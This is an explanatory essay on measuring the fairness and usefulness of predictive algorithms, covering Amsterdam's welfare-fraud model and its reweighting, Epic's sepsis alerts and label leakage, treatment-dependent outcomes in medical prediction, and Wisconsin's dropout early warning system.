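The weakness of the city's measure is that it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did have problems. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, which counts only applicants with nothing wrong, they were 70% more likely. Had the city brought both groups to 13.70% on its own measure, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. Someone concerned mainly with how a neighbourhood or community experiences the welfare office may prefer the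 city's measure, while someone concerned with the individual applicant who filled in every form correctly has good reason to prefer the false positive rate. Neither measure distinguishes a quick look at a bank statement from a home visit.

### How reweighting closed the gap

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. In this pre-pilot, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they tended to err against women and Dutch nationals instead.

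The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the model, and turned to reweighting. This leaves every label unchanged but makes some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. For a case in group s with label c, the weight is

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c),

which is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, half of them positive.

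| Group | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western (200 cases) | 120 cases, weight 0.83 | 80 cases, weight 1.25 |
| Western (800 cases) | 380 cases, weight 1.05 | 420 cases, weight 0.95 |

After weighting, positive cases make up exactly half of each group, and the training data gives less support for treating features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. Amsterdam's weights shifted the data in these directions.

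On the pre-pilot data, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Whether reweighting actually makes a model fairer depends on why the recorded rates differed. It removes some of the prejudice if prejudiced labelling produced the difference, but trains the model on a false pattern if the difference was real. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a real difference, using labels they knew to be correct. When a minority group had a higher true rate of an illness (13.5% compared with 10%), reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would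 not have revealed the problem. A missed illness harms the patient, whereas a missed case in Amsterdam spares somebody an investigation, though it may also let a debt build up.

### Narrowing one gap need not widen another

As a side effect, reweighting Amsterdam's model substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too.

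Lighthouse Reports calls it mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This overstates the theorem from the COMPAS dispute, which rules out closing every gap at once but not narrowing several of them.

The city's figures provide a counterexample. A model that made no mistakes would flag 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones. The gap in flagging would shrink from 18 percentage points to 13, and the other three gaps in the table would disappear. Every real model makes mistakes, but any change that reduces those mistakes, such as better data on income, could narrow all four gaps.

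Reweighting can also narrow two gaps without making a model more accurate overall. In the simulation with the higher-risk minority, it cut the difference in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the difference in missed cases from 10.3 to 2.1. But it does not do this reliably. One model type, a decision tree, had almost no difference in missed cases before reweighting and a difference of 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward. So the trade-off in Amsterdam was a finding about that model, and the city could only have discovered it by measuring.

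### What happened in the pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. When the model flagged an application, one employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms.

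In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than the old process had, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted to test for about another year. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

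The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to a project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Fewer false positives are hard to reconcile with more investigations and an unchanged success rate. The city may have meant the proportion of flags that were wrong, which is how it had worded its goal. That proportion could have fallen slightly while the number of people needlessly investigated rose. The two methods were also difficult to compare because, by Lighthouse's account, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so no applications were handled the old way at the same time.

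### Possible causes

The rise in investigations probably had a lot to do with the threshold. Lighthouse points out that the pilot produced many more false positives relative to false negatives than earlier tests had, as one would expect if the threshold was too low. The training data make this likely. Suppose that half the training cases were positive, that the real share is 7%, and that positives and negatives otherwise look the same in both settings. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among real applicants the odds are

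1.27 × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096,

which is a probability of only about 9%. A threshold with the intended meaning would have been about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share they should have flagged, so these numbers are rough.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the pre-pilot also used real applications and the model did well on them. Something else must have changed, unless the city used a different threshold or an unrepresentative set of applications in the earlier test.

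The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting people's work and income. Reweighting could have made the model more sensitive to such a change. Because Smart Check did not use nationality, reweighting could only change how the model used its 15 features. If non-Western applicants in the training data tended to have more registered addresses, for example, reweighting would have made additional addresses count less against an applicant. That adjustment would not correct the bias as intended among applicants for whom the pattern was weaker. According to the limited theory that Ionescu and colleagues cite, fairness corrections may also have less predictable effects when a model does not use group membership as a feature.

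The team had also chosen the correction after seeing the pre-pilot gap, and then judged it a success using the same applications. Some of that success may have been specific to those applications.

Chance is another possible explanation. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongful flags rather than 80. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the rate for men were 20%, chance would produce a 22% gap or larger less than 4% of the time. The comparison by nationality may be even less reliable if one group was much smaller than the other.

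Finally, the labels may have shifted. In both the pilot and the old process, city staff decided whether a flag was justified, and women and Dutch nationals had more wrongful flags. If staff cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, those groups would show more false positives regardless of who or what had flagged them. But staff had also judged the pre-pilot flags, and there the first model looked biased against men and foreigners. This explanation could account for the reversal only if the staff or their standards had changed.

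The evidence cannot separate these four explanations for the reversal, and several may be true together. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help distinguish the effect of reweighting from a change in the applicants, but it would flag some people whom nobody had investigated. Two assessors could judge the same files without knowing the applicant's nationality or whether the model had flagged the application, which would show how subjective the label was. The city could also have investigated a random sample of unflagged applications. This would have been the most informative check on the model's misses, but it would have led to more needless investigations.

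### Do such measurements matter to the people affected?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, doubts that much of this effort is worthwhile. His central claim in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) is that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". He sees fairness as a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including its staff, its rules and the possibility of appeal.

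One argument for this is that a system can have equal error rates and still be seriously unjust. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black and White defendants, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit later. A hiring tool that scored applicants at random could pass a bias audit. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed such audits, although there is little evidence that it can predict who will do the job well.

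People's responses to a risk score can also matter more than the score itself. In Kentucky, judges often overrode the score. White defendants there benefited more from risk assessment than Black defendants, mainly because judges in largely White rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere. Within a county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. Narayanan also argues that when governments wrongly accuse people of welfare fraud, what the victims most often lack is an explanation and a chance to appeal.

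Some of Amsterdam's critics reasoned in a similar way before the pilot, and their objections did not depend on its results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It wrote that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes.

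But the measurements exposed the failure. The pre-pilot figures showed a bias that the developers had tried to prevent by leaving out sensitive features. The pilot figures then showed that the correction no longer worked and that the model did not reduce investigations. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The Participation Council had made its case against the model more than a year earlier. In response, the city had removed some variables, including age, and continued with the project.

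Narayanan credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with real corrections. In his textbook, fairness measures are diagnostics that may reveal discrimination, and should not be used as constraints for a model to satisfy. Amsterdam used the same measure in both ways. The team required the model to have equal false positive shares before the pilot, and meeting that condition gave them misplaced confidence. The city then used the measure to check live decisions, and the results gave it a reason to stop.

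His argument does apply to what the city did not count. The reported pilot results cover flags and whether staff agreed with them. They do not include debts avoided, payments delayed or homes visited, although the city had projected that Smart Check would save up to 125 people from debt collection. Even if the pilot had achieved excellent error rates on every measure, it would have been unclear whether applicants were better off.

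### After the pilot

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, a process its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. In an internal note, the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam) describes efforts to limit bias in how staff assess applications and says it wants to treat an application as a request for help, after years of emphasis on checking.

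Dutch public bodies and their critics still disagree about risk scoring. NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), a February statement from a group of public service agencies, calls automated selection essential to their work but accepts that it requires care. In June, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), written for a Dutch public administration magazine, reported that there is strikingly little evidence that the algorithms are effective. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) adds harms that no comparison between groups would detect, including damage to privacy and to the presumption of innocence.

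In October 2026 Dutch media reported, based on an internal study and interviews with staff, that UWV, the national agency for employee benefits, fined people with bicultural surnames more often and more heavily after fraud investigations. According to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026), the agency apologised to anyone who had experienced discrimination, but said the study's data and methods were not good enough to support conclusions. It expected the results of a broader study by the end of the year.

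## Sepsis warnings, where treatment changes the recorded outcome

Unlike a welfare application, which stays the same while staff decide whether to investigate it, a patient's condition and records change while a model is scoring them. Doctors order tests and start drugs, which can alter both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

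### The developer's figure and an outside test

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, or true positive rate, was only 33%. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis.

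Doctors were already treating most of the 843 cases the model found. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference between its figure and Epic's to how sepsis cases were labeled. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, and the cases they overlook may count as negatives. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different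 definition of sepsis and its timing.

### Scoring only the hours before doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is) as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy over three periods.

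| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is no better than chance, since alerts on randomly chosen patients would also be right about 5% of the time. In 85% of sepsis cases, a doctor had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. A test that counts every score up to that point therefore credits the model with many warnings that came too late to be useful.

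Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, which can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. A program that flagged everyone with an antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80% and an AUC of 0.87, although its alerts would only repeat what doctors had just done. If the evaluator counted only predictions made before the orders, the program would flag nobody and its AUC would fall to 0.5. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage.

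Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop. The researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, partly because there is less information early in a stay. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and the extra drop is better evidence than the full drop that the model depends on doctors' suspicions.

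The scoring method may also have contributed. The study used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to get a high score, which would lower any model's AUC.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. The second version's label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection.

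Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only the scores from before a doctor's first order lowered the new model's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. The new model correctly identified sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising it. False alarms remained common, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to find 60% of cases.

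In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, another health system. Its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind federal quality reporting and 0.85 for one used in public health surveillance. They repeated Kamran's test and found little or no drop when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but the Sepsis-3 AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors in Michigan often ordered the lactate test first, so the new model may still benefit somewhat from doctors' early suspicions, but far less than the old one did.

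The new label also depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection means somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as a negative. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are already failing for another reason, that patient now meets the definition, and the alert is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because staff were seeing the alerts. But sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, and the silent test, in which alerts could not influence doctors, found similar accuracy.

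The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert a few hours before that time could therefore still come later than doctors would want.

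Measured accuracy also depends on whether an evaluator counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on the same scores from 31,951 stays. In the per-patient test, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest in the whole stay if it never did. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. In the other test, they checked every hour whether the patient's recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, an early false alert could silence a later correct one, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

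The hospitals in that study used Epic's general version without local training. This may help explain why the other two teams found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions over the next four to twelve hours. Even so, staff at Wong's four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

### Outcomes under a fixed treatment

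Treatment can distort the label even when every record is accurate. If a doctor gives antibiotics early enough, the patient may never develop the organ damage that the definition of sepsis requires. The record then shows no sepsis, and the model's correct warning counts as a false positive.

The best-known example of this problem is an early pneumonia system that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) traces it to the 1990s, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide which patients to admit. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. A second model, trained on the same data, revealed the asthma pattern because it produced rules that people could read. Doctors then pointed out that they often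 sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

Suppose that under ordinary care, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma and 20% of those with asthma would die, and that intensive care cuts the rate for patients with asthma to 5%. If all the patients with asthma and none of the others get intensive care, the recorded death rates will be 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated. But if a hospital used it to decide who could go without intensive care, it would choose the patients with asthma, and their death rate would rise to 20%.

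In symbols, let X be a patient's features, T the treatment given, and Y(t) the outcome that the patient would have under treatment t. A model trained on the records learns

E[Y | X] = Σₜ P(T = t | X) × E[Y(t) | X, T = t],

which mixes the danger of the illness with the hospital's habits in treating it. A doctor deciding whom to admit wants E[Y(t) | X], with the same treatment t for everyone. Tal calls the mismatch between these two quantities *target specification bias*.

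Tal distinguishes this problem from recording errors and from the use of a poor proxy, such as cost for illness. The pneumonia data recorded deaths correctly, and death was the outcome doctors cared about. The problem would not show up with more data from the same hospital, a different accuracy measure, or a rule that equalised error rates between groups. Finding it requires someone who knows how the hospital treats asthma, or at least a model that a doctor can read well enough to become suspicious.

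As a remedy, Tal suggests following metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of a second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Developers could likewise report how accurately a medical model predicts the outcome patients would have under a fixed treatment, with a margin of error.

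This is much harder for patients than for clocks. Records don't show how a patient would have fared under a treatment they did not receive, just as they don't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. Estimating that outcome requires either an experiment or assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the records. Tal acknowledges that experts may also disagree about which conditions to hold equal. Decisions also often require knowing the outcome under more than one treatment. For example, choosing who should get intensive care requires comparing each patient's prospects with and without it.

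The recorded outcome is the right target for some purposes. A hospital forecasting next month's deaths, for example, should assume that patients with asthma will continue to receive intensive care.

### How accuracy can rise while patients are harmed

When a hospital starts using a model, patients' treatment changes, and so does the data later used to test the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that using a model can make patients worse off even when it separates good from bad outcomes at least as well as it did before it was used.

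Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to give the therapy only to patients whom a model expects to survive at least six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

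Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% among patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for the others.

| | Everyone treated | Only predicted survivors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy of the model | 60% | 70% |
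| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, yet both performance measures improve, because all the additional deaths are among patients the model had predicted would die. Real doctors sometimes use predictions this way. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

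Conversely, a model's measured accuracy can fall because the model helps patients. In a second example, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would die under ordinary care. Doctors start treating everyone the model rates as high-risk, and deaths in that group fall from 40 to 15. The AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a model that had helped save 25 lives.

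Calibration has a similar problem. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then its use either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose outcomes were unaffected. We should therefore expect both useful and harmful models to become miscalibrated. The direction of the error can help distinguish them. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive, which is a sign that the model may be causing harm. However, a change in the patients or in other treatments could produce the same pattern.

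The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are more varied, so an evaluator cannot safely infer benefit or harm from a change in AUC. Given the result, sepsis prevented by alerts is a possible but unlikely explanation for the bad score of Epic's first model. Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 validation left out stays in which the model could have triggered alerts.

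### Whether alerts reduce deaths

An inaccurate alert can still be worthwhile if checking it takes little time and a missed case is often fatal. In the 2021 data, the model flagged 6,971 stays and found 183 patients whose antibiotics were late. If acting on those warnings had lowered these patients' risk of death by five percentage points, it would have saved about nine lives, or one for every 760 flagged stays. At five minutes per check, staff would spend about 63 hours for each life saved. The trade-off looks much worse if staff get repeated alerts for the same patient, start to ignore them, or give antibiotics to everyone flagged.

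The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths comes from a trial of a rule much simpler than Epic's model. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes an alert based on qSOFA, a short checklist of danger signs. At first the alert ran on all 45 wards without staff seeing it. Every two months the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in random order.

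*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports results for 60,055 patients. After an alert, patients on wards where staff could see it were 30% more likely to have a lactate test within 12 hours and more than twice as likely to have fluids ordered. Across all patients on those wards, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The alert used qSOFA, which predicts sepsis less well than Epic's revised model, according to Wong and colleagues, but it still changed care and probably saved lives.

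The size of the effect is less certain. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that the trial report emphasises the relative reduction and that its conclusion does not mention that only deaths in hospital counted. The trial was due to run from October 2019 to October 2021, and more wards had the alert in the later months, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusted for the pandemic and other changes over time. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. At that rate, treatment would have to start about four hours sooner to cut deaths by 15% through speed alone. The alerts may have helped in other ways, such as closer monitoring, or the estimated reduction may be too high. Patients on the alert wards also started dialysis more often and had more *C. difficile* infections,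 which antibiotics can cause.

The evidence for machine-learning alerts is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman et al., 2026) found no randomised trial in which an AI sepsis alert reduced deaths. One of the largest studies in the review covered TREWS, an alert system that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 flagged patients with sepsis, mortality was lower when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. But all these patients had an alert, and doctors may respond faster to clearer cases or on quieter shifts, so the difference does not measure the effect of having the system.

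*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports another study, in which in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital system introduced a deep-learning alert. In a before-and-after comparison like this, a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in the British National Health Service, found 5% to 12% lower odds of death after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

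Randomised trials show that machine-learning alerts can speed up treatment. Taj and colleagues review an American trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

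Evidence on whether Epic's own model helps patients is conflicting. After Kamran's study appeared, a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). One such study, by Cull and co-authors, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly vulnerable to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Counting more mild cases would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that the model's first version did not speed up antibiotics for patients with sepsis. Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's measured whether using the revised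 model reduced deaths, and both call for research on its effects on patients.

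## Dropout predictions in Wisconsin schools and whether they raised graduation

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school within four years. School records show fairly plainly whether a pupil graduated, whereas a sepsis label depends partly on what doctors do. The DEWS label is close to the target outcome, although it counts a pupil who needs a fifth year as a failure. According to the department's fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, about 6,000 pupils were dropping out of the state's public schools each year, and the system was meant to help schools intervene early. Accurate scores could reduce dropout only if schools acted on them and their help worked.

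### How accurate the scores were

DEWS used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores, suspensions, family income, race and statistics about the pupil's school. The score ran from 0 to 100 and came with a margin of error, usually about 3 points. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a pupil was high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. School counsellors used the categories mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

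Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly a decade of the system's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They focused on about 215,000 eighth-graders who had a score and whose later graduation they could check.

| Risk category | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 83% | nearly 97% |

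The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work. Of every 1,000 pupils, DEWS labelled about 110 high-risk, and roughly 33 of those did not graduate on time. About 35 pupils in the other two categories also did not graduate on time, so DEWS had labelled about half of all late or non-graduating pupils high-risk.

Most pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time, but some of these apparent false alarms could be successes. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk prediction ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", because it should lead to help that enables the pupil to graduate.

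The scores were also too pessimistic at every level. Effective help would produce this kind of error too, but not one this large. White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated around 80% of the time, and no effect that the study considers plausible could explain that 45-point gap. The scores still ranked pupils broadly correctly, which matters most when a counsellor works down a list.

DEWS ranked pupils incorrectly across racial groups. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. Pupils with disabilities and those from low-income families were at a similar disadvantage. Yet the scores for non-White pupils, pupils with disabilities and low-income pupils were closer to the true probabilities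 than the scores for other pupils, so anyone who compared only the size of the calibration errors would have concluded that DEWS served these groups better.

### What a high-risk label did for graduation

Pupils labelled high-risk graduated less often than others, but this doesn't show the label's effect, because they were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled high-risk, and one at 78.6 was labelled moderate-risk, although the two were practically alike. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is probably the cause.

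In symbols, let u be the score plus the margin, and let Y(high) and Y(moderate) be 1 if the pupil would graduate on time under that label and 0 otherwise. The effect at the cut-off is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5].

The researchers estimated the effect by fitting a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using only pupils within one point of it, and measuring the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They did the same for the boundary between low and moderate risk. Pupils on either side had similar attendance, family income and racial make-up, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move a pupil across.

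| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, or a small harmful one. The interval is wide because fewer than 1% of the 215,000 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width of the window around the cut-off and rose to 5.7 when they halved it, and both intervals again included zero.

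The estimate covers only the effect of changing the label for pupils near the cut-off. Pupils far from it, such as those with a score of 30, may have benefited more or less. The department also let schools choose their own thresholds. If counsellors did so, or gave moderate-risk and high-risk pupils the same attention, DEWS could have helped many pupils without producing a jump at 78.5. The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the cut-off. Adding DEWS's outputs to a prediction of graduation that already used the pupils' features barely improved it (AUC 0.863 against 0.862), but this test works only if differences between each year's models were effectively random.

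About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and the main analysis included only those, so low use is not an obvious explanation for a weak effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help pupils received, so what districts did after logging in is unknown. A weak effect could therefore mean that the help did not work or that pupils near the cut-off received little of it.

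Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have also found little effect, though they were too short to measure graduation. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Knowing the school instead of the pupil

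Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on every available feature, including data on individual pupils, and another only on features of the school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local income. Among about 40,000 pupils not used in training, they looked at the 11% whom each model rated least likely to graduate. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen by the first model and 68% in the group chosen by the second.

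They argue that this difference hardly matters for targeting help. Suppose help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points. That help would be wasted on a pupil whose chance is already 99%, but both groups are far below that level. Helping the roughly 4,400 pupils in either group would produce about 220 extra graduates.

This equivalence assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevented one in eight failures, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, and the individual data would be worth having. But help could also produce more graduates in the second group, which was chosen by school. That group had better attendance and test scores, so its members may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

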